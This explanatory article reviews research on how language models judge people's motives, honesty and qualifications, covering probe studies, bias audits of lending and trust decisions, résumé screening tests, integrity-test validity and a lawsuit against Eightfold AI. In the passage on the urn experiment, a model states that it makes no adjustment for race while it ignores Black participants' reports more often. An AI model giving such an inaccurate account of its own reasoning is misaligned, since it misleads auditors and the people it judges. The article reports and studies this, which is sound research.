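To make the two comparable, they converted both to a scale on which 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. They treated hostility as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of wanting to help. Suppose the model gives duty an average rating of 5.5 in texts that state it and 3 in texts that state hostility. A rating of 6 for Dr Bauer's sense of duty then becomes (6 − 3) / (5.5 − 3), or 1.2.

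| Motive | Told compliance office: probe | Told compliance office: rating | Told authorities: probe | Told authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Wish to help | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The probe's reading and the model's rating of hostility were both close to zero. If the model had detected strong hostility and concealed it, the reading would have been well above the rating. The small gaps of 0.12 and 0.15 were not statistically significant, though slight concealment remains possible. For the two good motives, the ratings were far above the probe's readings. The model even rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of people explicitly described as acting from duty.

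A low reading for hostility is informative only if the probe can detect hostility when it is present. When Wu and Shi added that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. As a control, they added an irrelevant sentence saying that it happened on a Tuesday afternoon, and the reading barely changed. A sentence giving Dr Bauer a reason to resent Dr Schmitt raised both the reading and the rating by a little over 0.2.

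The probe for self-interest did less well. A sentence about the two physicians competing for a post raised the model's rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. The model must have used information that this probe missed, so the probe's low reading is weaker evidence than the hostility probe's. Part of the gap for the good motives could have a similar explanation, because the original story only implies those motives and the probes were trained on texts that state motives outright. Wu and Shi acknowledge that the probes may not capture everything the model computes about motives.

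The researchers also altered the model's internal numbers, but no single change reproduced the human pattern of ratings. Adding 88% of the average difference in those numbers between texts stating hostility and texts stating duty raised the average hostility rating to match the human one. This is evidence that the model's ratings depend on the pattern they had found. But the change also raised the ratings for self-interest and the wish to help, and the latter was already higher than the human rating. Moving the numbers away from duty hardly changed the duty rating until the shift reached about 80% of the full difference, after which the rating fell steeply.

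Wu and Shi argue that the two differences from human ratings need different remedies. Developers might correct exaggerated ratings of virtue by adjusting them to match human data. Applying the same adjustment to hostility would raise the model's ratings without making it better at recognising malice.

These internal measurements come from one model, but other models give similar ratings. Wu and Shi put the same questions to four recent Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated him as keener to help, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Gemma rated the silent physician lower than people did on duty and the wish to help, but also on self-interest and hostility.

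### Motives in the model's own words

A list of motives prompts a judge to consider each one, so ratings may not show which motives a judge would think of unaided. Brotzeller and colleagues had also asked 201 people to explain, in their own words, the conduct of Stephan, an insurance employee who discovers that his coworkers have given customers misleading advice. He either keeps quiet or reports it, and the story has four versions like those for Dr Bauer. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then sorted the human and machine answers by motive without being told which were which.

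People mentioned a hostile motive in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, depending on the version, and Gemma did so in 0% to 1%. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma mentioned hostility in 55% to 93% of answers. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair in his apartment, Gemma mentioned hostility in 0% to 7%, so the grudge accounted for most of the change.

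The difference between 10% and 1% is hard to interpret. If 10% of people mention malice, a few may be convinced of it while the rest haven't considered it, so the figure doesn't mean that each person sees a 10% chance of malice. Running one model 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times than like asking 100 people, so the answers may cluster around whichever explanation it rates most likely, even if it gives some weight to others.

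It is also unclear whether 55% to 93% is too high, because no human participants read the version with the grudge. Someone with a grudge can still report misconduct mainly because it is wrong. But the result shows how much Gemma's explanation depends on what a record's author chose to mention. A manager who adds one sentence about an old quarrel could change the model's account of why an employee complained.

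The answer format also affected whether Gemma appeared to emphasise duty more or less than people did. When rating Dr Bauer, Gemma rated duty about as highly as people did if he told the compliance office, and more highly than they did if he told the authorities. When answering in its own words about an employee who reported to the company or the regulator, it mentioned duty in only 35% of answers, compared with 72% to 74% for people, and was more likely than people to mention helping others. The two stories differ, so the format may not explain all of this.

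### When charity is a mistake

The human ratings don't show whether the models were too charitable to Dr Bauer, since people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. Finding out would take many real cases in which the motive later became clear, perhaps from private messages. Wu and Shi describe the models as having a different prior, or starting assumption, that idealises people.

Whether a charitable assumption is reasonable also depends on what the judge is asked. Suppose one whistleblower in ten acted mainly from hostility. A judge asked for the most likely motive in an ordinary case would be right never to answer "hostility", but if asked for the probability of hostility, the same judge should say 10% rather than almost zero.

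In the story, Dr Schmitt's fraud is a fact, so Dr Bauer's motive affects only what readers think of Dr Bauer. In real files, the accusation itself may be in doubt. Dana's file, for example, includes a colleague's complaint that Dana took credit for shared work. Suppose that a fifth of all complaints are made out of spite, and that 40% of these are accurate, compared with 80% of those made in good faith. With no other information, a complaint then has a 72% chance of being accurate. A model that assumes every complaint is made in good faith would put the chance at 80%, so its generous assumption about the colleague would be slightly unfair to Dana. If the colleague did have a grudge but the file didn't mention it, the correct figure would be 40%, and the model's estimate would be too high by 40 percentage points instead of 8.

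### Blaming the narrator

Models can also be harsher than people. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used 131 relationship dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose cases on which human raters had disagreed, with an average rating of exactly 3 on a scale from 1 (the poster is to blame) to 5 (the others are). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick all blamed the poster more than this on average, but Qwen3 did not show the same tendency.

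GPT-4o averaged 2.86, only 0.14 points from neutral, when it was given no role. Some of that gap could come from how the dilemmas were chosen, because cases that happened to divide the original raters evenly might not divide a larger group evenly.

It is also unclear whether blaming the author is a mistake. Someone describing a quarrel usually wants to look good, so a reader might reasonably assume that the full story is less favourable. But the account may contain more of the author's own actions, doubts and regrets than anyone else's, which gives a reader more to criticise. A candid narrator would then be judged more harshly than one who left things out. Either explanation could produce the same average score.

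Differences between the tasks could explain why this result seems to conflict with the models' generosity towards Dr Bauer. Dr Bauer reports a definite fraud, and most people approve of reporting fraud. The Reddit authors are in disputes with no obvious wrongdoer, and the question makes any excuse for one side count against the other. Some models are also harsh when an act looks clearly wrong, as they were with the silent physician. The models in these studies therefore don't share a general tendency to think well or badly of people.

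### Changes in role and wording

The role a model is given can affect how harshly it judges. Liu and colleagues had each model answer as 500 invented people who varied in age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. Politics and personality made the most difference. GPT-4o blamed the author most when playing someone on the authoritarian right and least when playing someone on the libertarian left. Characters high in conscientiousness assigned more blame, and those high in agreeableness or openness assigned less. GPT-4o's average for every group was still below 3, so the roles changed how much it blamed the author without reversing its overall tendency. An employer who told a model to act as a strict compliance officer might get harsher judgments of the same employees.

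Simple demographic details had less effect on the whistleblower ratings. Wu and Dreher estimated that making the imagined respondent about 16 years older changed the models' average ratings of motives by no more than 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. Asking a model to play many different respondents may therefore produce much less varied answers than asking many real people.

The models' ratings also changed very little with how the reader learned of the events. One version said the events had happened recently in the reader's own team, while the other said the reader had heard about them some time afterwards. People who read the second version rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower on average, but no model's rating changed by more than 0.07. The wording may not explain the human difference, because the second group was also about 16 years older on average and the original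 researchers had recruited it differently.

This kind of stability is desirable when a change of wording doesn't change the facts, but it can be a fault when the wording carries information, such as when a file distinguishes what a manager saw from what the manager heard. Wu and Dreher's comparison can't show whether the models ignored that distinction, because Dr Bauer's actions were equally certain in both versions.

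## Whether the person's group changes the judgment

Learning that Dana, the invented employee, is Muslim or sixty years old would not help anyone judge whether Dana took credit for a colleague's work. A counterfactual audit tests whether such a detail changes a model's judgment anyway. The auditor copies a record, changes one feature, such as the person's religion, and compares the model's ratings of the two versions. Since a model's answers can vary from run to run, the auditor has to repeat the comparison many times before attributing a difference to religion.

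A consistent difference shows that the model treats equal records unequally, which could expose an employer to a discrimination suit. It doesn't show which rating is accurate. If a model rates Dana's honesty at 4 out of 5 when she is described as Christian and 3 when she is described as Muslim, the right answer could be 4, 3 or something else. Passing the audit isn't evidence of accuracy either, because a model that gives everyone a 3 will always pass.

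Some features may also help predict the outcome. A 60-year-old who wants to start a business has usually worked for longer than a 20-year-old, so a lender who offered them different amounts might be predicting repayment correctly. The audit can't show whether the lender should be allowed to use age this way, which is a question of law and fairness.

### Loans, babysitters and trip guides

Lerman and Dover's comparison of five models with human participants was also a counterfactual audit. For each of five scenarios, they wrote 144 descriptions of a person, covering every combination of competence, benevolence and integrity (each high or low), sex (male or female), age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim). Each model judged every description 12 times, for 43,200 judgments in all. About 1,000 people, 200 per scenario, judged one description each.

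The model first commented on the person's prospects. Depending on the scenario, it then decided how much to lend a friend starting a business, how much to donate to a friend's charity, how many days to travel with a guide, or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. In the remaining scenario, it answered four questions about trusting a senior manager. Finally, it rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5. Lerman and Dover used a regression to estimate how much each rating and each demographic detail added to the decision when the others stayed the same. The results for the loan follow, in dollars. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

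| Difference in the borrower | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more point of competence | 16,524* | 5,923* | 17,573* | 7,167* | 10,831* | 4,148* |
| One more point of benevolence | −1,905* | −527* | −5,577* | 484 | −1,305 | −7,508* |
| One more point of integrity | 9,902* | 4,823* | 10,335* | 11,489* | 13,950* | 8,910* |
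| Male, not female | 5,415* | 2,676* | 7,302* | 1,912* | 7,684* | −4,270 |
| Aged 60, not 20 | 23,155* | 16,626* | 34,683* | 10,788* | 14,517* | −4,174 |
| Muslim, not Christian | −6,156* | −4,955* | −554 | −275 | 925 | 3,746 |
| Jewish, not Christian | 3,017 | 1,749* | 13,860* | 2,619* | 13,094* | 4,518 |

Competence and integrity raised the amount lent by every model and by people. Benevolence seems to have lowered it in most columns, but this may be a side effect of the method. People's ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.87, so the regression could barely separate their effects, and overstating the effect of one would make the other look harmful. On its own, benevolence had almost no relationship with the amount people lent. In the manager scenario, all five models gave benevolence some weight, while people relied on integrity and, to a lesser extent, competence.

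Demographic details had large effects. GPT-5 lent a 60-year-old $23,155 more than a 20-year-old with the same ratings, as much as it added for 1.4 extra points of competence. It lent a Muslim $6,156 less than a Christian, about as much as it took off for 0.6 fewer points of integrity. All five models lent more to men, by about $5,000 on average.

The same model could favour a group in one decision and not in another. GPT-5 gave Muslims $113 more than Christians when the money was a donation. All five models gave larger donations to older people, but the advantage of being 60 ranged from $96 to $1,684. In the babysitter scenario, no demographic detail changed the answer by more than about a quarter of an hour, and in the manager scenario nearly all the effects were negligible. Gemini 2 Flash recommended 12 fewer days with a male guide than with a female one, but the person asking was a young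 woman planning to travel with the guide through remote places, so the guide's gender may have been relevant. An audit of one decision is therefore weak evidence about another. Results for one model don't reliably carry over to other models either. Lerman and Dover also used different versions of Google's models in different scenarios.

They conclude that the models were more biased than people. The models' biases were certainly more consistent, and the loan results for age support the conclusion. But for gender and religion, the estimates for people are about as large as those for several of the models. Those for people may have missed statistical significance because there were only 201 participants, who probably had very different ideas of a normal loan.

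The regression may also understate the models' bias, because it controls for each model's ratings of the person. If a model rated Muslims lower on integrity and lent them less for that reason, the smaller loans would count as an effect of integrity rather than religion. Comparing the average loan for each religion would avoid this problem, since every religion appeared with every combination of traits.

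### What models expect in a trust game

In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) used this game to measure how much 20 models expect receivers to return. Each model saw five past transactions and predicted the share that a receiver would return next time. A program then generated five new transactions from that prediction and showed them to the model, repeating the process for 30 rounds. Because so little information passes from one round to the next, the starting figures gradually lose their influence and the predictions settle around the model's own assumptions.

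In earlier experiments, people returned 37% on average. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human pattern, so Yan and colleagues used it to test different descriptions of the sender. Its average prediction ranged from 30% to 45% for senders such as a doctor, an AI, Mark Zuckerberg and Mahatma Gandhi. For invented senders, it predicted a return of 18% if the sender was neither warm nor competent, 20% if only competent, 35% if only warm, and 45% if both.

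These figures are GPT-4.1's predictions of how well others will treat the sender, not its ratings of the sender's trustworthiness. They also aren't evidence of unfairness, because Gandhi and Zuckerberg have different records and people may actually repay warm senders more generously. Giving otherwise identical senders different religions would turn the experiment into a counterfactual audit.

### Identical evidence from different people

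In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) varied the described race and status of a person whose evidence stayed the same. The model has to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from, one holding mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour, and the model rates the report's reliability from 0 to 1.

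Suppose the two urns are equally likely and four-fifths of the chips in each are its main colour. If a participant who is right 80% of the time reports a red chip, the probability of the mostly red urn should rise from 50% to 68%. If the participant is right only 50% of the time, the report gives no information and the probability stays at 50%.

Arnold and colleagues ran 6,600 sessions with six models, some of them at both low and high reasoning effort. They used 22 descriptions of participants, such as "a Black participant" and "a white elementary school girl". The participants' reports were true 80% of the time, but the prompt didn't include this figure. Most models often chose exactly 0.5, which amounts to ignoring the report.

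| Model and effort | Set aside, Black participant | Set aside, white participant | Reliability otherwise, Black | Reliability otherwise, white | Overall gap, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.055 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.050 |

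If a model sets aside a share s of the reports and gives the rest an average reliability of d, its overall average is

(1 − s)d + 0.5s.

Luna's figure is 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants. An auditor who left out the sessions in which Luna set the report aside would wrongly conclude that Luna slightly favoured Black participants.

Averages over all sessions can also mislead. Luna set aside 27% of reports from a Black male professor and 10% of those from a white male professor, yet its average trust was 0.77 for both. This happened because it trusted the Black professor's remaining reports more, at about 0.87 against 0.80. A Black professor's report would still have been more likely to be ignored, so an auditor needs to count refusals and neutral answers separately.

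A model could reasonably decline to trust a stranger because they have no track record, but that reason applies equally to everyone. Luna's explanations didn't reveal the inconsistency. In one session with a Black male professor, Luna wrote that it was making no adjustment for race, gender or profession, and then chose 0.5.

Arnold and colleagues attribute the problem to training that discourages models from using race. They think a model may ignore a person's evidence altogether to avoid judging them by race. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers tested only finished models, so they couldn't observe what the training had changed. Irrelevant details such as being left-handed also made models set more reports aside, which suggests that sensitivity about race isn't the only cause. In Spanish, OpenAI's models often mentioned identity when explaining why they had set a report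 aside if the participant was described as "afrodescendiente", but never if the word was "negro".

Two simple instructions made the problem worse. With Luna at low effort, a warning that reports were sometimes inaccurate raised the share it set aside from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. Telling it to treat the description as irrelevant led it to set aside 63% to 93% of reports from each group.

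Telling the model whether each report was true worked better. In another version of the game, the model was scored on its reliability estimates and told after each of 12 rounds whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in at least four of the five configurations tested. Employers can seldom provide such feedback, because they rarely find out whether a judgment of someone's honesty was right. Scoring without feedback could backfire. Luna at low effort disregarded nearly every report when it was told that it was being scored but never told whether the reports were true.

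### Credit for success and blame for failure

A model could also treat people unequally by explaining the same result differently. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave three models about 140,000 prompts describing successes and failures in ten areas of life, such as a Chinese person named Wei winning a national maths competition. The models chose between effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The researchers varied people's names to signal their gender, nationality, race or religion, and calculated

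d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck),

where each word stands for the probability the model gave that explanation. If a model gives effort 40%, ability 30%, difficulty 20% and luck 10%, d is 0.4. A positive d means that it mainly credits or blames the person, and a negative d that it mainly points to circumstances.

Aya Expanse 8B, the smallest model, mostly explained outcomes by difficulty and luck, while Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B relied most on effort. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups receive less credit for success and more blame for failure, but some of their results don't fit this pattern. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more personal explanations than men from the same groups, and models often blamed French and German people personally for their failures. The main test for people described alone was also whether each group's d differed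 from zero. This test can show that a model tends to credit or blame members of a group, but not that it treats them differently from anyone else.

Raj and colleagues also described two people with the same outcome. All three models attributed failure more to the person than they did when only one person was described. Aya and Llama did the same for success, while Qwen gave more weight to circumstances. The researchers regard Qwen's response as undesirable because it gives people less credit, but it may be good reasoning, since two people passing an exam is some evidence that the exam was easy. By the same logic, two people failing is some evidence that the exam was hard, so the more worrying result is that all three models blamed people more when someone else had failed too.

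Raj and colleagues acknowledge that no explanation in this experiment was correct, because the prompts contained no information about how hard anyone had worked or how difficult the task was. The results also bear more on conscientiousness than on honesty, since a lazy student and a hard-working one may be equally truthful.

### Judging character from a face

A record can influence a judgment through more than its text, for instance through the face in a profile picture. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. Most used computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had altered in steps to make them look more or less competent or trustworthy to people. A model saw two versions of a face and chose, for example, which person was more competent, or which one to hire as a university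 president, back as a start-up founder or trust with retirement savings.

| Model | Chose the more competent-looking face as more competent | Recommended that person for the job or investment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

GPT-4o also chose the more trustworthy-looking face as more trustworthy 73% of the time. When asked who was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster, it picked the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time. The researchers had first dropped questions that GPT-4o wouldn't answer, so these results don't show how often it would refuse to accuse someone based on their face. It also chose monkeys that people had rated "nice" as more trustworthy in 66% of trials.

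These percentages measure agreement with human impressions. The computer-generated faces don't belong to real people, so no choice between them could be accurate. Lehr and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people's judgments of character from faces have little or no basis in reality, so a model that agrees with people here has learned the same mistake.

Consistent choices don't necessarily reflect a strong preference, because a model that must choose between two faces with no other information may pick the same one nearly every time even if its preference is very slight. Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the more competent-looking face only 63% of the time, and suggest that GPT-4o may have amplified the human bias. But the human figure may be lower partly because people disagree with one another, whereas the GPT-4o figure comes from one model answering repeatedly.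 The experiments don't measure how much a face would matter beside a long employment history. An auditor could test this by attaching different faces to the same application.

### Impressions a model doesn't report

An auditor who asks a model what it thinks of someone may miss a difference in how it judges people from different groups. In Deas and McKeown's experiments, small models' stated impressions of a message's writer matched the intended trait at close to chance when the writer seemed to be asking, and only 60% to 81% of the time when the question was about a text's author.

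Deas and McKeown then trained linear probes, the kind of formula Wu and Shi used to look for motives, on the numbers each model computed while reading the messages. The probes identified the intended warmth with about 80% to 90% accuracy and the intended competence with about 75% to 85%. So those numbers contained information about the writers that the models' answers often did not reflect.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the probes learned from many thousands of labelled messages and the models were given no examples. A system that only counted words also did fairly well on warmth, though not as well as the best probes. "Accuracy" here means recovering the trait a model had used to write a message. Human readers largely agreed with those labels, but a real person who writes a curt message may be kind.

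A probe can also detect information that a model never uses. To test whether the impressions affected replies, Deas and McKeown applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. Messages that the probes scored as warmer and more competent tended to receive better replies, as rated by a larger model. Those scored as less competent received replies with more vague or uncertain wording. The impressions may therefore influence replies, but clear and polite requests may simply be easier to answer well.

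The probes also responded to dialect, which can suggest a writer's race without anyone mentioning it. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Deas and McKeown compared tweets in African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak, with tweets in the English of most white Americans. In Llama 3.1 8B, the more a tweet resembled African American Language, the lower the probe scored its writer for competence (a correlation of −0.52) and warmth (−0.32).

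Tweets in different dialects may also differ in topic and tone, so the researchers repeated the test with pairs of texts that had the same content in each dialect. The African American Language versions again received lower readings for competence and, to a lesser extent, for warmth. One possible reason is that the messages the models had written for people low in competence contained more slang and informal spelling, and some of these features also occur in African American Language.

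Such a model might tell an auditor that two writers are both warm and competent but give one of them worse help. A better audit than asking for impressions would compare how the model responds to matched messages, including its scores, the quality of its replies and how often it declines to answer. Probes could help explain any difference, but they require access to the model's internal numbers, which outside auditors usually lack for commercial models.

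## Screening applicants for jobs and visas

Employers use language models mainly to judge whether applicants are qualified. Judging whether applicants are honest or dependable is a different task, but a model can give the same kind of score for both from the same résumé, so an employer may treat evidence of how well it does one task as evidence of how well it does the other. Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly how well models judge qualifications, but have hardly tested how well they judge integrity.

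### Résumés with a known right answer

Real applicants are hard to use in a test because nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating pairs of résumés in which one was deliberately made better than the other. They collected 186 job advertisements and had two models write résumés that met each job's requirements exactly. The models then made worse versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and better versions by adding qualifications the employer preferred.

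Nine models compared the pairs and could decline to choose. They also compared pairs of equally qualified candidates, whose résumés differed only in wording and in signals of race and gender, such as names. For these pairs, the correct response was to decline. The table gives results for seven of the models. Its first two columns cover the résumés written by Claude, which were slightly harder to tell apart than Gemini's, and the last column covers software engineering jobs.

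| Model | Chose the better résumé, one qualification apart | Chose the better résumé, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 91% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 86% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 76% | 96% |

The two Llama models tended to make different kinds of mistakes. Across all pairs of candidates, 94% of Llama 3.3's errors were refusals to choose, while 65% of Llama 3.1's were choices of the worse candidate. If those shares also held for pairs one qualification apart, Llama 3.3 picked the better candidate in about 93% of the pairs where it made a choice, and Llama 3.1 in only about 73%. An employer who had a person review the undecided cases would do better with Llama 3.3, despite its lower score.

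The best of these models are good at this task, and newer ones are probably better. But real applications are messier, and accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points when Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit.

How an employer asks the question also matters. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used a similar method to make 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, including backend software engineer and orthopaedic surgeon. Four recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged each résumé 20 times. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected missing qualifications much better than decisions to shortlist or reject. For example, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé for the software engineer job an average score of 72.0, and 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, but it shortlisted both versions every time.

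The same score meant different things from different models. The cutoff that best separated the candidates a model shortlisted from those it rejected was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a score of 60 would suggest acceptance by MiniMax-M3 and rejection by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models had to identify whether particular qualifications were present, the share of missing requirements they caught ranged from 26% to 87%.

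In direct comparisons of two candidates, all four models picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it was shown second. Two picked it less than half the time when it was shown first. An employer can reduce this problem by running every comparison in both orders, which doubles the computing bill.

### Why these tests say little about integrity

In both studies, the researchers put a qualification into a résumé and checked whether the model noticed it. They treated everything in the résumé as true, which is reasonable for a test of reading comprehension. But much of judging an applicant's integrity is finding out whether the résumé is true, which neither study tested.

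Suppose two applicants submit identical résumés claiming five years of bookkeeping experience, but one has only two years. Even a language model that assessed résumés perfectly would have to give both applicants the same scores for qualifications and honesty, although one of them is lying.

Castleman and colleagues found that models chose correctly 81% of the time when résumés differed in "soft skills" such as passion or curiosity, compared with 85% for educational credentials. The candidates were invented, so the 81% measures how often models noticed mentions of these qualities, not how well they could identify people who have them. Adding "known for my integrity" to an application would likewise test a model's reading without showing whether the applicant has integrity.

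A comparable test of integrity would need old applications from people whose later conduct is known, for instance from audits that covered every employee. Such a test would still leave out rejected applicants, which distorts the result. Suppose a model's honesty ratings correlate at 0.3 with later conduct among all applicants, and the employer hires only the half with the highest ratings. If both measures follow a bell curve, the correlation among those hired will be about 0.19, because their ratings span a narrower range. An employer who checked only its own staff would therefore underestimate how well the model predicts conduct among applicants, and could not tell how many honest people it had rejected.

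### What applicants tell a chatbot

Résumés rarely describe a person's conduct, but an interviewer can ask about it directly. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* tested a chatbot that asked 15 questions about how people had behaved at work, three for each Big Five trait. The participants were 130 American students and 88 working adults, none of them applying for a real job. The researchers compared their answers with those of 203 working adults in Switzerland who had answered the same kind of questions from human interviewers in a practice selection interview.

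People gave the chatbot an average of 48 words per question and the human interviewers 166. Over 15 questions, that is about 700 words compared with 2,500. The shorter answers also contained less explanation and context, which a judge needs to tell a lasting trait from a response to circumstances. The chatbot may not be the only cause, since its users typed while the Swiss participants spoke to human interviewers, and the groups differed in other ways. The gap could have been larger if the Swiss participants had not been told to keep their answers brief.

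A zero-shot Llama 3.1 model scored the typed answers much as trained human raters did, with average correlations of 0.68 for the students and 0.73 for the working adults. This shows agreement about what people wrote, but it is less certain that the answers revealed the trait being scored. The human raters' scores for conscientiousness correlated at 0.35 with the students' self-descriptions, but at almost exactly zero with the working adults'.

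The scores also failed to separate the traits well. People who scored high on one trait under a given method tended to score high on the others under that method too, and by one measure the method affected the scores more than the trait did. A high score for conscientiousness may therefore partly reflect a long or fluent answer.

The study included one outcome close to integrity, a questionnaire on harmful behaviour at work. The researchers tested whether the model's score for each trait improved on self-reported personality as a predictor of that behaviour. One of the ten tests, covering five traits in each of two groups, was statistically significant, for openness among the working adults. If the tests were independent and the model's scores were useless, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

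### How well conventional integrity tests work

Employers have used written integrity tests for decades, so these are a natural standard for judging any new method. The tests contain either direct questions about attitudes to theft and past dishonesty or questions about traits such as dependability and self-control. Unlike honesty ratings produced by language models, they have a large body of evidence relating scores to conduct at work, though psychologists disagree about what it shows.

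In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt combined 665 results and estimated that scores on integrity tests correlated at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. This estimate corrects for imprecise ratings and for the narrower range of scores among people who are hired. Much of the data came from the companies that sell the tests.

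Chad Van Iddekinge, Philip Roth and colleagues (2012) applied stricter rules about which studies to include, in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*. Their estimate for job performance was 0.15. It was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. For misconduct at work, the overall figure was higher, at 0.32, but it depended heavily on the criterion:

| How the studies measured misconduct | Correlation with test scores |
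|---|---|
| Employees' own reports | 0.42 |
| Employers' records | 0.15 |
| Reports by other people | 0.11 |

Test publishers replied that the review contained coding errors and had left out relevant research, such as laboratory studies. The disagreement about the criterion is harder to settle. Self-reports probably overstate how well the tests predict conduct, because someone willing to admit to theft when tested is also likely to admit it in a survey. Records include only the people who were caught, so they probably understate it. By the earlier formula for scores that follow a bell curve, 64% of the people who scored above the median on the test would also be above the median for good conduct if the true correlation were 0.42, and 55% if it were 0.15.

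A vendor who offers honesty ratings from a language model would have to show that the ratings do at least this well. The vendor would also need to test them against records or audits, since ratings that only matched applicants' claims about themselves would have the same weakness as the 0.42 figure.

### Eightfold and the law on consumer reports

Employers often buy scores from another company, and applicants may never learn that the scores exist. In January 2026 two Californian job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold collects information that applicants never supplied, such as social media profiles and location data, and uses it to score each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. It also alleges that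 employers typically look only at people with high scores. The alleged output includes descriptions of personality, such as "team player" and "introvert", according to a law firm's summary of the case, Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

Kistler and Bhaumik argue that the scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970. This claim doesn't require them to prove that the scores are biased. The Act's definition of a consumer report includes information that an agency supplies for decisions about employment, credit or insurance, if it bears on a person's credit or "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". The wording reflects the business of the time. The bill's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described one company with files on 45 million people that covered drinking, adultery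 and reputation, largely collected by talking to neighbours.

If the Act applies, Eightfold will have to meet its requirements on disclosure and consent, and applicants will have the right to be told of an adverse decision and to dispute errors. Eightfold denies that the Act applies. In a statement quoted by Fisher Phillips, another law firm, Eightfold says it does "not scrape social media and the like". In April it asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its July brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold added that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports.

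The source of the data could therefore be decisive. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the Act, published guidance on algorithmic scores for workers. Under that guidance, a company could fall under the Act if it produced scores using data from anyone other than the employer receiving them, including the company's other customers. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in 2025. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) notes that this did not change the statute, which the court must now interpret for itself. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled when the firm published its review about a month later.

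Inside Class Actions (2022) describes an earlier ruling on a company that scored shoppers for risk, allegedly using their purchase histories and social media. The court held that the score was not a consumer report and stressed that it had no bearing on anyone's eligibility for credit. That reasoning would not by itself help Eightfold, because the Act also expressly covers eligibility for employment.

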